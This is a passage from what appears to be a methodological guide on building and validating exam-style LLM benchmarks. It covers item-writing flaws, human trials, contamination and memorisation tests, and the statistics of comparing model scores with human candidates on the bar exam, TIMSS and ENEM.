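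A benchmark can also cover the exam's topics but not its skills, or cover both and still leave out something that matters only for models. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME problems, which use numbers chosen for calculation by hand. These problems would pass any check of topics, but they don't test arithmetic with awkward numbers. A grid with a row for number theory would not reveal that gap unless it also had a column for such arithmetic.

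The developer should also record what the benchmark leaves out. Suppose 20 of the 200 exam questions show a photograph of a wound or a heart trace, and candidates must also pass a practical assessment. A text-only benchmark then covers at most 90% of the written paper and none of the practical, and the missing questions are probably concentrated in acute care. In *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), Isley, Gilbert and colleagues used a practice paper for AP Statistics, an American exam that can earn school pupils college credit. They kept the 24 multiple-choice questions that worked as plain text and left out those with figures or tables. Reading graphs is a large part of statistics, so the remaining questions test a narrower range of skills than the original paper.

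Few benchmark developers seem to select their items this carefully. Bean and colleagues started their review with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search left 2,189, a language model screened these down to 522, and 29 experts chose the final 445 and answered a fixed list of questions about each. Of the benchmarks, 12.3% used only convenience sampling, meaning they took items from readily available datasets, and another 27.0% used it for some of their items. Only 17.1% drew any items at random, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

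These percentages are approximate. When two reviewers assessed the same 46 articles, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Bean and colleagues also describe their 38.2% figure for reuse in two ways, once as reuse of human exams and other existing sources and once as reuse of earlier benchmarks or human exams. The review excludes benchmarks that companies publish outside conferences, and those may be better or worse.

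### Checking how the items are written

An item in the right cell can still be a bad question. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used LLMs to check 12 benchmarks against 19 rules for writing multiple-choice questions, taken from education research. Under these rules, a question should have, for instance, one right answer, plausible distractors, and a stem whose grammar does not give the answer away. Questions from student exams broke fewer rules than those written by crowd workers or generated by models.

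Such flaws affect model scores. Ten LLMs averaged 75% on items that broke two or more rules and 83% on the others. When Balepur and colleagues removed the flawed items, some models moved up or down two places in the ranking of ten. Removing the same number of items at random changed the ranking less.

Making a benchmark harder can introduce new flaws. MMLU-Pro added LLM-written distractors to MMLU questions, and scores fell as intended. But in one question about how an element's atomic number changes, the answer marked correct is "zero" and one of the new distractors is "does not change," so a model that knows the answer has to guess between them. By BenchMarker's count, the share of questions with more than one correct option rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro.

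LLMs are useful for a first pass over the items, but they can't replace expert reviewers. Balepur and colleagues tested 23 LLMs, and the best agreed with human raters on writing flaws with a kappa of 0.53 for benchmark items and 0.33 for questions from student exams. LLMs were also unreliable at fixing flaws. Three models tried to fix questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. They reduced the share with two or more flaws from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but introduced a new flaw in more than half of the questions.

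### Trying the items on people

The best evidence that new items resemble the exam questions comes from giving both to the same people. For example, 200 nursing students about to qualify could answer 40 retired exam questions and the 40 new items under supervision. The developer would mix the two sets in random order, so that tiredness affects both equally, and then compare their difficulty, discrimination and total scores.

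If the students average 68% on the retired questions and 74% on the new ones, the new items are six points easier. A candidate who just passes the exam with 65% would then score around 71% on the benchmark, so the model's 75% is about four points above the pass mark instead of ten. The trial also gives a rough estimate of each item's difficulty. If 30% of 200 students get an item wrong, the margin of error is about six points either way.

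To measure how well each new item separates stronger students from weaker ones, the developer should correlate students' results on it with their scores on the retired exam questions, not with their totals on the new items. If the new items all favor fast readers, for example, each might correlate well with the new-item total even if the items are poor.

Suppose the total scores on the two sets correlate at 0.60. Reliabilities of 0.64 for the 40 exam questions and 0.70 for the new items limit the expected correlation to 0.67, so the correlation corrected for unreliability is 0.90. With 200 students, sampling error gives a range of about 0.50 to 0.68 around the observed correlation, or 0.75 to 1 after correction. This result would rule out a weak relationship between the two tests, but it wouldn't establish that they are interchangeable.

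The study by Isley and colleagues, one of the largest with AI-written questions, used a different design in which no student took both kinds of test. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote multiple-choice questions from each college course's own materials, rejected those it rated unsuitable, and selected the ten it rated hardest. In 71 classes, 1,208 students took these tests. In another 20 classes, all in statistics, 478 students took ten questions that o3-mini had selected from the AP Statistics paper. Every student had taken the same pre-test of quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester, so the researchers could put both groups on one ability scale with the two-parameter model of item response theory.

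| | AI-written items | AP Statistics items |
|---|---|---|
| Share answered correctly | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (b) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (a) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Reliability at the ability each test measures best | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Isley and colleagues conclude that the AI-written questions performed comparably to the experts' questions. This is fair for discrimination, where the difference of 0.09 has a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.25. But the AI-written questions were much easier, even though o3-mini had picked the hardest ones. Using the averages in the two-parameter formula, a student of average ability has a 64% chance of answering a typical AI-written item correctly and a 40% chance for a typical AP item. Easier questions may suit a course test, which is what the researchers wanted, but in an exam-style benchmark, a difference of that size would make a comparison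 with the pass mark meaningless.

The design has other weaknesses, most of which Isley and colleagues acknowledge. They did not assign the tests at random, and only statistics classes took the AP questions, so differences between the tests could reflect the subject as well as who wrote the questions. The comparison also assumes that students' ability stayed the same between the pre-test and the end of the semester. If one group learned more than the other, its questions would look easier than they were. Instructors could set the tests as homework, so students could have had outside help. Developers most need to know whether AI-written and expert-written questions would rank the same students in the same order, and the study can't show this because different students took the two tests.

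Small trials can be worse than none if developers take their results at face value. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test* (2025), Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues gave 45 students 22 questions that GPT-4o had written for a course on language processing. Experts rated the questions 4.5 out of 5 on average, and the researchers report strong discrimination. But all students gave the same answer to five of the questions, so those five can't separate stronger students from weaker ones. Of the other 17, ten have negative discrimination in the published estimates, meaning that stronger students were less likely to get them right. The researchers report an average discrimination of 0.75, but the values they list average −0.13.

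The questions may be better than that suggests. The statistical model combined the students' answers with the star ratings they gave the questions, so its "ability" scale may partly reflect how generously they rated, though this is hard to tell with 45 students. Experts rated the questions highly, but that did not establish that the questions were good, and the study had no human-written questions for comparison.

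### When a lower score on new questions points to memory

Human trials can also help detect contamination. Suppose a model answers 85% of the 200 published exam questions correctly but only 75% of the 40 new ones. It may have memorised some of the published answers, or the new items may be harder. The students scored six points higher on the new items, which suggests that those items were not harder and makes memorisation a serious possibility. If the students' scores had instead fallen from 68% to 58%, harder items would be enough to explain the model's drop.

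Forty items are too few to measure most drops in score. If a model scores 85% on 200 questions and 75% on 40, the 10-point difference has a margin of error of about 14 points. To reduce the margin to eight points, a developer would need about 190 questions in each set.

Two sets of questions can also be equally hard for people but not for models. If the new dosage questions had longer decimals than the old ones, students with calculators would hardly notice, but a model without one might make more mistakes. Equal human scores are therefore necessary for the argument but not sufficient. Comparing models with each other also helps. If one model drops by 20 points and 11 others of similar strength drop by two, the difficulty of the new items can't easily explain the difference, since all 12 answered the same ones. This comparison fails only if all the models have memorised the old questions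 to a similar degree.

In the best-known study of this design, *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) tested whether models had memorised GSM8k, a popular set of school arithmetic problems that OpenAI released in 2021. They built a matching set, GSM1k, for which human annotators wrote 2,108 new problems without help from any LLM, following GSM8k's distribution of solution steps. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problems on which the two answers differed, nearly a third of the total. After further checks and a selection to match the size of GSM8k's answers, 1,205 problems remained.

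The researchers then tested whether people could tell the two sets apart. Annotators shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a second check, 14 annotators solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones, so the new set appeared slightly easier. With so few people, though, the results would also fit a new set about a tenth harder. GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data predates GSM8k, did about equally well on both sets. This is a useful control, although models that old can probably solve few problems of either kind.

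The drop in scores varied widely between models, reaching about eight points for the worst. Nearly every version of the Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed little or no drop, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new set. Some models at every level of performance showed no drop, so harder questions are unlikely to explain the drops in the others. Even the models with large drops had not merely memorised answers. Phi-2, for example, lost six points but still solved more than half of the new problems.

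Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the drops came from memorised text. A model usually assigns a higher probability to a passage it has seen in training, so they measured the probability each model assigned to the GSM8k problems. Models that assigned higher probabilities tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. Math-Shepherd had a large drop but assigned the GSM8k problems a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose public training data contains a few GSM8k problems, had hardly any drop. Developers can also inflate a score by training on very similar problems, or by choosing the version of a model that does best on the benchmark. All of these cause a drop on new questions, so the drop doesn't show which one is responsible.

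For annual exams, published human results make it easier to compare a model's scores on old and new papers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) compared models' scores on the 2024 AIME, which was widely available online, with their scores on the new 2025 AIME, using the human score distributions for both years to adjust for difficulty. Many models scored 10% to 20% higher on the 2024 problems than the human results would predict. The comparison rests on 30 problems a year (two AIMEs of 15 problems each), but a shift in the same direction across many models is suggestive of contamination. As with GSM1k, some of the gain may come from training on similar problems.

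### Looking for traces of the old questions

Researchers can also look for contamination directly, most simply by searching the training data, though usually only the model's developer can do this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which presents a family of open models, describes such a search. The developers scanned their data for runs of eight word fragments that also occurred in questions from 208 benchmarks, and removed the matches for the 18 benchmarks on which they report results. The paper notes that this method misses paraphrased or translated questions. It also misses exams that are not on the list, so the developer of a nursing benchmark can't assume that anyone has filtered out the nursing exam.

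Outsiders can instead search the web for the questions, assuming that models have probably trained on what is publicly available. The results depend heavily on the search tool. Balepur and colleagues found 45% of their sample of MMLU questions online. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, found 13.8% of theirs, using the search service Tavily and a stricter rule for what counts as a match. Balepur and colleagues also measured how well search services agreed with people who looked for the same questions by hand. Google with GPT-5 as judge had a kappa of 0.44, and Tavily only 0.20. Both erred mostly by missing questions that people could find. Exam questions were online more often than others, largely because they appear on flashcard and tutoring sites.

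Even a correct match shows only that a model could have seen the question. In Balepur and colleagues' data, models scored 85% on the MMLU questions found online and 75% on the others, but on questions from the SAT, an American admissions test, they scored lower on those found online. Removing all the online questions did not change the ranking of the ten models. Questions that many websites copy may also be easier or more familiar in content, so memory may not explain the ten-point gap on MMLU.

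A more direct test is to hide part of a question and ask a model to restore it. Reddy and Karmakar tested six models on 513 MMLU questions, removing a distractor in one version and a long word from the stem in the other. They report signs of memorisation for 72.5% of questions on average. This figure is almost certainly too high. A missing word is often obvious from the context, as in "The solution contains 50 mg per ___," and language models are good at predicting missing words. A distractor is harder to guess, but the researchers counted a match even if only half of the words agreed. Models restored the exact distractor in 14.2% of cases, and some of these are guessable too, for instance when the other options are "increases" and "stays the same." The study lacked a control set of new questions that no model could have seen. If models restored 10% of those distractors exactly, only the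 excess over 10% on the MMLU questions would suggest memorisation.

The strongest evidence of exposure comes from models that write out test questions without being shown them. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a test of four base models, which have not yet had the training that turns models into assistants. The researchers gave each model some solved examples and one test question, then let it continue writing after its answer. They counted another test question as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question, all its options and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a set of school science questions, and 80.1% of GSM8K. It also reproduced a typing error from a set of programming problems. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced none of OpenBookQA and 0.8% of GSM8K. All four models reproduced between 0.9% and 3.8% of AGIEval, a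 collection of questions from admissions and licensing exams.

Exposure on that scale does not necessarily inflate scores by as much, because a model may well be able to solve a question that it has also memorised. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* introduces an adjusted score that counts every leaked question as wrong, which lowers ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moves it from first place to last among the four models. The published GSM8K figures allow a fairer comparison between leaked and other questions. ERNIE scored 91.2% overall and 17.2% after the adjustment, so it got about 92% of the leaked problems right and about 86% of the others. On OpenBookQA, it correctly answered about 97% of the questions that had not visibly leaked.

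These numbers may mean that the model is good enough to answer most of the questions without having seen them, or that it memorised more questions than it wrote out. The continuation test can't distinguish the two explanations, because a model may fail to recite a question it has seen. Testing the model on new questions of known difficulty could help tell them apart.

### Reworded, recent and private questions

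A developer who suspects contamination can reword the old questions, use questions written after the model was trained, or keep new questions secret. None of these methods protects completely, and *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) classifies types of contamination by the countermeasure they defeat.

The easiest way to make unseen items is to reword existing questions. If a model has memorised a question's exact text, changing the words should lower its score. Reddy and Karmakar tested this by having GPT-4o rewrite about 100 MMLU questions in two ways. One version used different wording, and the other also replaced names with descriptions, so that the model had to work out who or what the question was about. Average accuracy over six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% with new wording and to 54.5% with descriptions. In law and ethics, the descriptions lowered accuracy by nearly 20 points.

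The researchers take this as evidence that the models rely on familiar wording, but they didn't check whether people also found the new versions harder. Working out that "the president who took office after Lincoln's death" is Andrew Johnson takes more effort than reading his name. GPT-4o gained nine points on the rewordings, perhaps because it had written them. The average drop for the descriptions is also reported inconsistently, as 7.0 points in the results by model and 11.5 in the results by subject, although both cover the same questions and models. DeepSeek-R1 scored only 29% on the original questions, barely above chance for four options. The researchers attribute this to an unusual form of memorisation, but a fault in reading the model's answers seems more likely.

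Rewording also misses some contamination. If a model has learned from a leaked question that the answer is 5 mL, and why, it will probably recognise a reworded version. For the nursing benchmark, changing the numbers in a dosage question is a better test than changing the wording, because the memorised answer is then wrong. This works only for questions that involve a calculation, and the new numbers should be no harder to work with than the old ones. Reddy and Karmakar recommend writing new questions and trying them on people first.

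Using recent exam papers avoids having to write new questions. A model can't have memorised a question that didn't exist when its training ended, and the exam body has usually checked the questions and will publish human results. In MathArena, Balunovic and colleagues test models on mathematics competitions as soon as the problems come out and put a warning beside any model released later. Papers have to be replaced as they age, because newer models could have trained on them. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a follow-up, only one of the problem sets in the original MathArena is still actively maintained, and the project has added the AIME of 2026. Comparing a model tested on the 2025 paper with one tested on the 2026 paper again requires human results to allow for the difference in difficulty.

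A recent date doesn't guarantee that the content is new, either. Licensing bodies often reuse questions or change only a few details, so a question from this year's paper may have been on a revision site for years. Dates offer no protection if a model can search the web during the test. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this search-time contamination and notes that it inflates scores even on benchmarks that were clean when built. The developer should switch off web access, or at least read the record of what the model looked up.

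Private questions, such as those in the Spanish entrance-exam set UNED-ACCESS 2024, are harder to find by either route. But other researchers can't inspect them for wrong keys or poor distractors, and they have to trust the reported scores. Balunovic and colleagues add that the owners of some private benchmarks have given certain companies access and not others. Secrecy is also incomplete, since testing a commercial model means sending the questions to the company that runs it. Nor does it prevent a company from training on similar questions. (A benchmark about a fictional organ rules out memorised facts more thoroughly, but no exam covers its content.)

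Zhang and colleagues found a reasonable compromise. They kept GSM1k private, published their testing code, and promised to release the problems by June 2025, or earlier if three independent open models reached 95%. They also held back a few finished problems in case the companies whose models they tested had kept the rest. The developer of the nursing benchmark could do the same by writing 80 items to the exam plan, trying them on the 200 students, and dividing them into two sets of 40 that the students found equally difficult. The developer could then keep one set private and publish the other with a unique marker string, which Bean and colleagues recommend because it helps model developers filter the items out of training data. A model that later did much better on the public set than on the private one would deserve a closer look, though with 40 items in each set, the gap would have to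 be nearly 20 points to be distinguishable from chance.

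## Comparing total scores of models and human candidates

Most reports that a model has passed an exam rest on the direct check of the good-score claim, which compares the model's total on the original questions with the totals of human candidates. A fair comparison takes five steps:

1. Mark the answers by the exam's own rules, including any weights, partial credit or minimum scores for separate parts.
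2. Convert the number of right answers into the exam's scaled score.
3. Choose the group of people to compare the model with, and describe it.
4. Match the conditions: time, reference material, images and number of attempts.
5. Report an interval. If the result is a percentile, convert both ends of the interval.

### Scaled scores and pass marks

Exams from different years are rarely equally hard, so many exam bodies convert the number of right answers into a scaled score. If this year's nursing exam is harder than last year's, 130 right answers might earn the same scaled score as 134 did last year. Readers easily mistake scaled scores for percentages. On the multiple-choice part of the American bar exam, for instance, answering about 76% of the questions correctly has earned 158 points out of 200, which is 79% of the maximum.

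Sometimes only the exam body knows how to convert the number of correct answers into the reported score. *Can We Trust AI to Govern AI?* (Witherspoon, Aye and Hao, 2025) tested ten models on the official sample papers for four certificates in privacy and AI governance. Three papers had 90 multiple-choice questions, and the fourth had 99 after the researchers dropped one that asked for an ordering. Candidates need 300 points on a scale of 500 to pass, but the professional association that runs the exams weights the questions by a secret formula. The researchers estimate that candidates must answer roughly 66% to 83% of the questions correctly to pass, and elsewhere they say that 85% would guarantee a pass.

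Most of the results are too high for this to matter. GPT-5 answered 84 of the 90 questions on US privacy law correctly, and the Wilson interval for that score, 86% to 97%, lies above even the strictest estimate of the pass mark. But six of the 40 results fall between 66% and 83%, where an outsider can't tell a pass from a fail. Two more are exactly 75 out of 90. The paper treats these as definite passes, although the interval for that score runs from 74% to 90%.

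Witherspoon and colleagues conclude that the best models match or exceed human performance. But they had no human scores, only an approximate pass mark, and a pass mark is the lowest score a successful candidate can get. Their results support the narrower conclusion that the best models would probably pass.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated Uniform Bar Exam, which many American states use to license lawyers, with a score around the top 10% of test-takers. The model is long out of date, but the claim remains a very good lesson in how much a percentile depends on the comparison group. (A score's percentile is the share of a group that scored lower.)

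Half of the exam's 400 points come from 200 multiple-choice questions and half from essays and practical writing tasks. GPT-4 received 158 points for the first half and 140 for the second, a total of 298. The usual pass mark is 270.

Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, looked for the source of OpenAI's 90th-percentile figure for GPT-4. The organisation that writes the exam publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI's report cites no source for the figure. The most likely source is a chart from the February 2019 exam in Illinois that puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. The median score in Illinois, converted to the Uniform Bar Exam's scale, was about 264 in February and 282 in July. On a July chart, GPT-4's score is at about the 68th percentile.

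July candidates also include people repeating the exam, about 23% of the total. No chart exists for first-time candidates alone, so Martínez estimated their distribution. Their published average on the multiple-choice part is 143.8. Because the exam body scales the written part to match, he doubled this to get an average total of 287.6. He then assumed that the scores follow a bell curve and worked out its standard deviation from a pass rate:

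standard deviation = (pass mark − average) / z

Here z is the point on a standard bell curve with the failing share of candidates below it. The resulting standard deviation is about 35 points, so GPT-4's score of 298 is about 0.3 standard deviations above the average, at the 62nd percentile.

For a comparison with people who passed, he removed everyone below 270. That is 31% of first-time candidates, so the share of passing candidates below GPT-4 is (62 − 31) / (100 − 31), or 45%. (The paper's abstract gives 48%, which is its figure for a score of 300.) These are GPT-4's percentiles in each group:

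| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written part |
|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates | 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July candidates | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| First-time candidates who passed | 45th | 69th | 15th |

GPT-4's score is the same in every row. The last figure in the table is probably somewhat too low because Martínez counted everyone who scored below 135 on the written part as failing. Some of them would have passed by doing well on multiple choice.

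Which human candidates a model should be compared with depends on the claim being made. In the New York State Bar Association's *Why ChatGPT-4's Score on the Bar Exam May Not Be So Impressive*, Martínez recommends first-time candidates for a general comparison and people who passed for a comparison with lawyers. Candidates in both groups had little reason to aim for a high score, since they gain little by exceeding the pass mark. A percentile on a licensing exam therefore means less than one on a university admissions test.

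For an exam-style benchmark, differences between the columns matter as much as differences between the rows. A multiple-choice imitation of the bar exam would have placed GPT-4 at about the 79th percentile of first-time candidates and would not have shown that its written work was below average.

The written half of the score is also less trustworthy. Official examiners train for the task, follow a rubric for each essay and first mark 30 sample essays blind to agree on a standard. The researchers who tested GPT-4 were lawyers, but they report no rubric or examiner training. They compared its essays with good answers that the state of Maryland publishes without disclosing their marks. Other lawyers then marked blinded samples and gave the same or higher marks. Martínez calculates that if the written score were nine points lower, GPT-4 would fall from the 42nd to the 24th percentile of first-time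 candidates on that part.

Martínez replicated the multiple-choice score, averaging 75.6% over 50 runs against 75.7% in the original test. Changing the prompt affected the score more than repeating the test did. GPT-4 scored 70.9% when the prompt only asked it to answer the question, and 79.5% when the prompt included sample questions with explained answers. Among first-time candidates, those scores are at the 64th and 87th percentiles. The Wilson interval for 76% on 200 questions is 69% to 81%, slightly wider than the range between those two scores, so even an exact percentile chart for the right group would leave the percentile uncertain by more than 20 points.

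The researchers who first tested GPT-4 rejected Martínez's conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. Their paper had mentioned the percentile only in a footnote. Its main claim, that GPT-4 passed, is much safer, because it would be wrong only if the written score were more than 28 points too high.

### Matching the candidates' conditions

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska et al., 2025) came unusually close to real exam conditions. The researchers entered three models for the 2025 exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which settles disputes over public contracts. They didn't know the questions in advance, kept to the candidates' time limits and submitted one set of answers for each model.

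On the 50-question knowledge test, GPT-4.1 scored 74% and Bielik, a Polish model, scored 70%. Claude 4 Sonnet hit its provider's request limit and answered only 30 questions within the hour, 20 of them correctly. It therefore scored 40% under the exam's rules, or 67% of the questions it answered. A developer should report both figures, because the first is the right one for judging whether the system would pass the exam and the second is a better guide to how much law the model knows.

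The models could also search a database of statutes and rulings, while human candidates relied on memory. Jury members speculated that a person with the same access would have scored perfectly. A developer can match the conditions by removing the database or by comparing the models with people who took an open-book version of the exam. Without the database, GPT-4.1 scored 72%.

The number of attempts is the easiest condition to break without noticing. Before the exam, Karp and colleagues chose an elaborate search method because it had done best on earlier exam papers, and they submitted the answers it produced. Afterwards they tried a simpler method, and GPT-4.1 scored 84%. Reporting that score as the exam result would have given the model a choice of attempts that no candidate gets, so they reported the later trials separately.

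The written part shows why official marking matters. Each model had to draft a judgment, and the official jury gave GPT-4.1 37 points out of 100, Claude 30 and Bielik 8, with 50 needed to pass. When the researchers had GPT-4o mark the same judgments by the official criteria, the scores were 88, 90 and 85. All three models would have passed comfortably on the automatic marks alone.

If a model can't process images, the developer can leave out the 20 nursing questions that show a photograph or a heart trace. The developer must then recalculate the candidates' scores on the remaining 180, because the published pass mark and percentiles apply only to the full 200-question exam.

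### Eight models among 42 students

The Polish jury's comments suggest that it knew the judgments came from AI, which may have raised or lowered the marks it gave. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem in a mock version of the Thai bar exam. Forty-two people preparing for the real exam spent three hours under supervision, writing essays by hand on three questions of commercial law. Eight models answered the same questions, and the researchers copied the models' essays into the same kind of answer booklet and shuffled all 50 booklets together. The three examiners, who had written the questions, didn't know that any model was taking part.

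The models averaged 13.1 points out of 30 and the students 12.0. The model average means little because it depends on which eight models were chosen, so the individual scores are more useful. Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro each scored 20, one point below the best student. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 16, and the other five models scored between 8 and 12.

The conventional pass mark for three questions is 15. The paper reports that two of the eight models passed (25%), compared with 36% of the students, and suggests that one could describe the models as underperforming. But its results table shows three models above 15. Because there are only eight models, correcting this one miscount raises their pass rate to 38%, above the students' rate.

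A small human group also makes percentiles imprecise. A model that beats exactly half of 42 students is at the 50th percentile of that group, but its position among all such candidates could plausibly be anywhere from the 36th to the 64th. That range is the Wilson interval for 21 out of 42, and it doesn't include uncertainty in the model's score.

Marking was a further source of error, even with qualified examiners. One examiner marked each question for all participants, and the other two later marked a sample of five booklets. On three answers to the second question, one examiner gave 1 or 2 points and the others gave 6 to 8. All three agreed that the conclusions were right, but the answers did not cite a decisive section of the law, and the official marking rules don't cover that case. A participant could lose five points or more, a third of the pass mark, depending on who marked the answers.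 The comparison between models and students is still fair as long as both leave out such citations about equally often.

### Why the benchmark has no percentile of its own

In all these studies the models answered the same questions as people or, in the privacy study, the exam body's own sample papers. The developer of the 40-item nursing benchmark has only new questions, which may be easier than the exam's, so the exam's percentile table may not give the right rank for the model's 75%. Suppose candidates' exam scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 68% and a standard deviation of 10 points. A candidate who scores 75% on the exam is then at the 76th percentile. If the new questions are easier, the model would probably score below 75% on the exam and rank lower.

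Psychometricians solve this by linking the two tests, which requires either shared test-takers or shared items. For the first method, suppose the 200 nursing students who tried out the new items go on to sit the full exam. They average 68% on the exam, with a standard deviation of 10, and 74% on the benchmark, with a standard deviation of 12. The developer converts a benchmark score into the exam score that is equally far from the average, counted in standard deviations:

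linked score = exam average + (exam SD / benchmark SD) × (benchmark score − benchmark average)

For the model, this gives 68 + (10/12) × (75 − 74), or about 69%. If the students are typical candidates, the model is at about the 53rd percentile rather than the 76th.

The model's Wilson interval of 60% to 86% converts to exam scores of 56% to 78%, and to percentiles from about the 12th to the 84th. Testing more students would hardly narrow this range, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the small number of items. The model is probably somewhere among ordinary candidates.

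The second method is to include some retired exam questions in the benchmark. Suppose the exam's candidates averaged 70% on 20 such questions and a class of students averages 66% on them. The class is about four points weaker, so if it averages 70% on the new items, the candidates would probably have averaged about 74%. Models may have seen the retired questions in training, which would inflate their scores on those questions.

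Both methods measure how much easier the new items are for students, but the difference in difficulty may not be the same for models. If the new items raise students' scores by 6 points but models' scores by 12, the conversion removes only half of the models' advantage. A developer can check this by giving several models both tests and seeing whether their scores differ between the tests by about as much as students' scores do.

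### Placing models on a human scale

Item response theory (IRT), which puts ability and item difficulty on one scale, makes such links more precise. Researchers take the item values that an exam body has already estimated from human answers, keep them fixed, and find the ability that makes the model's pattern of right and wrong answers most probable. This places the model on the same scale as the candidates, even if it answered only some of the questions.

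The pattern of correct answers matters because some items are better evidence of ability than others. For example, a test might have four items of equal difficulty (b = 0), two that separate candidates sharply (a = 2) and two that barely do (a = 0.5). Under the two-parameter model, an LLM that gets only the two sharp items right has an estimated ability of 0.86, while an LLM that gets only the other two right has an estimate of −0.86, even though both answered half of the items correctly.

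*PATCH! Psychometrics-AssisTed BenCHmarking of Large Language models* (Fang, Oberski and Nguyen) sets three conditions for using a human test in this way. The test must have a clearly defined human population, its questions must be available, and either the human answers or the item values must be available too. Few tests meet all three. The researchers chose the 2011 round of TIMSS, an international study of school mathematics and science, which tested about 4,000 eighth-grade students in each of 56 countries and regions.

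One study gave four models 88 released mathematics questions, including the pictures in more than a third of them, and marked the answers by hand with the official rubric. GPT-4 with vision scored higher than the average student of every country, both by percentage and by IRT. Other places in the ranking depended on the scoring method. Gemini-Pro-Vision was below the Russian average by percentage and above it by IRT, and Hungary dropped from 11th to 16th. GPT-4's lead over South Korea, the highest-scoring country, was statistically clear in percentages but not in IRT scores.

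Even the IRT interval is probably too narrow. Fang and colleagues ran each model with 11 slightly different instructions and combined the 11 ability estimates as if they were separate measurements, although all of them come from the same 88 questions. The comparison is also with national averages, so a model that beats the average South Korean student can still be far behind many individual students.

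Brazil's university entrance exam, the ENEM, meets the conditions too, because the government publishes both the item values and the candidates' answers. Taschetto and Fileto, in *Evaluating Large Language Models through Multidimensional Item Response Theory*, used the official values to place ten models on the candidates' scale. They also fitted a model with a separate ability for each of the exam's four subject areas. Two of the ten models had almost the same total:

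| | GPT-4o | DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole exam, correct | 74.9% | 75.4% |
| Whole exam, ability | 1.73 | 1.27 |
| Mathematics, correct | 29.6% | 68.2% |
| Mathematics, ability | −0.42 | 1.69 |
| Natural sciences, correct | 80.0% | 66.7% |
| Human sciences, correct | 95.6% | 82.2% |
| Languages, correct | 93.3% | 84.4% |

If candidates' abilities have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, GPT-4o is at about the 96th percentile and DeepSeek R1 at about the 90th, even though R1 got slightly more questions right. The paper gives no margins of error for these estimates, so the difference may be less certain than it appears.

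IRT changes less than this pair suggests. *Cognitive Endurance, Talent Selection, and the Labor Market Returns to Human Capital* (2023) reports that the share of correct answers accounts for 88% of the variation in human candidates' official ENEM scores. For the ten models, the published figures give a rank correlation of 0.96 between accuracy and ability. IRT mainly affects test-takers whose totals are close. The gap in mathematics is obvious from the percentages, without a four-dimensional model. Estimating the four abilities jointly rather than separately changed no score by more than 0.12.

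One estimate in the study looks wrong. Llama 4 Scout answered only 27% of the mathematics questions correctly, fewer than GPT-4o, yet its estimated ability is 0.80, more than a standard deviation above GPT-4o's. An unusual pattern of answers could produce this, but an error seems more likely.

A deeper problem is that human item values may not describe a model's answers. Researchers can check this by comparing how unpredictable the answers are with how unpredictable they should be according to those values. Infit, a common measure of this, is near 1 when the two agree. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) reports this check for an LLM that answered a questionnaire in the roles of different people. On 12 of the 14 items, the LLM's infit was between 0.45 and 0.68, against 0.80 to 1.27 for people, so its answers were much more predictable than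 they should have been. An exam might give a different result, but a developer who places a model on a human scale should run the same check.

### What an equal total leaves open

If a model and a candidate both get 150 of the 200 nursing questions right, they did about equally well on that paper, but little else follows from their equal scores. On ENEM, GPT-4o had almost exactly the same total as DeepSeek R1, yet it would be a poor choice for a school that needed help with mathematics. People with equal totals differ too, but exam bodies have evidence about what else a typical candidate with a given score can do.

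A developer can test whether that evidence carries over by comparing the model's score on one part of the exam with the scores of people who matched it on another part. The bar exam figures allow a rough version of this test. GPT-4 scored 158 on multiple choice, where first-time candidates average 143.8 with a standard deviation of about 18. If multiple-choice and written scores correlate at 0.7, candidates with 158 on multiple choice would average about 154 on the written part, and about 86% of them would score higher than GPT-4's 140. With a correlation of 0.5, about three-quarters would.

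The Polish exam results suggest the same conclusion, though there are no human scores for comparison. GPT-4.1 answered 74% of the questions about procurement law correctly, but the jury gave it no points for its use of legal provisions in the judgment.

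## Correlating model scores on the benchmark, the exam and practical tasks

A developer who can't recruit nursing students for a trial can still test the ranking claim with models alone. The most common method is to give the same models both the benchmark and the exam, then correlate the two sets of scores. A Pearson correlation, written r, is 1 when the two sets rise together along a straight line and 0 when they have no linear relationship. It ignores how high the scores are, so a high correlation is no evidence for the good-score claim.

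### A correlation of 0.98

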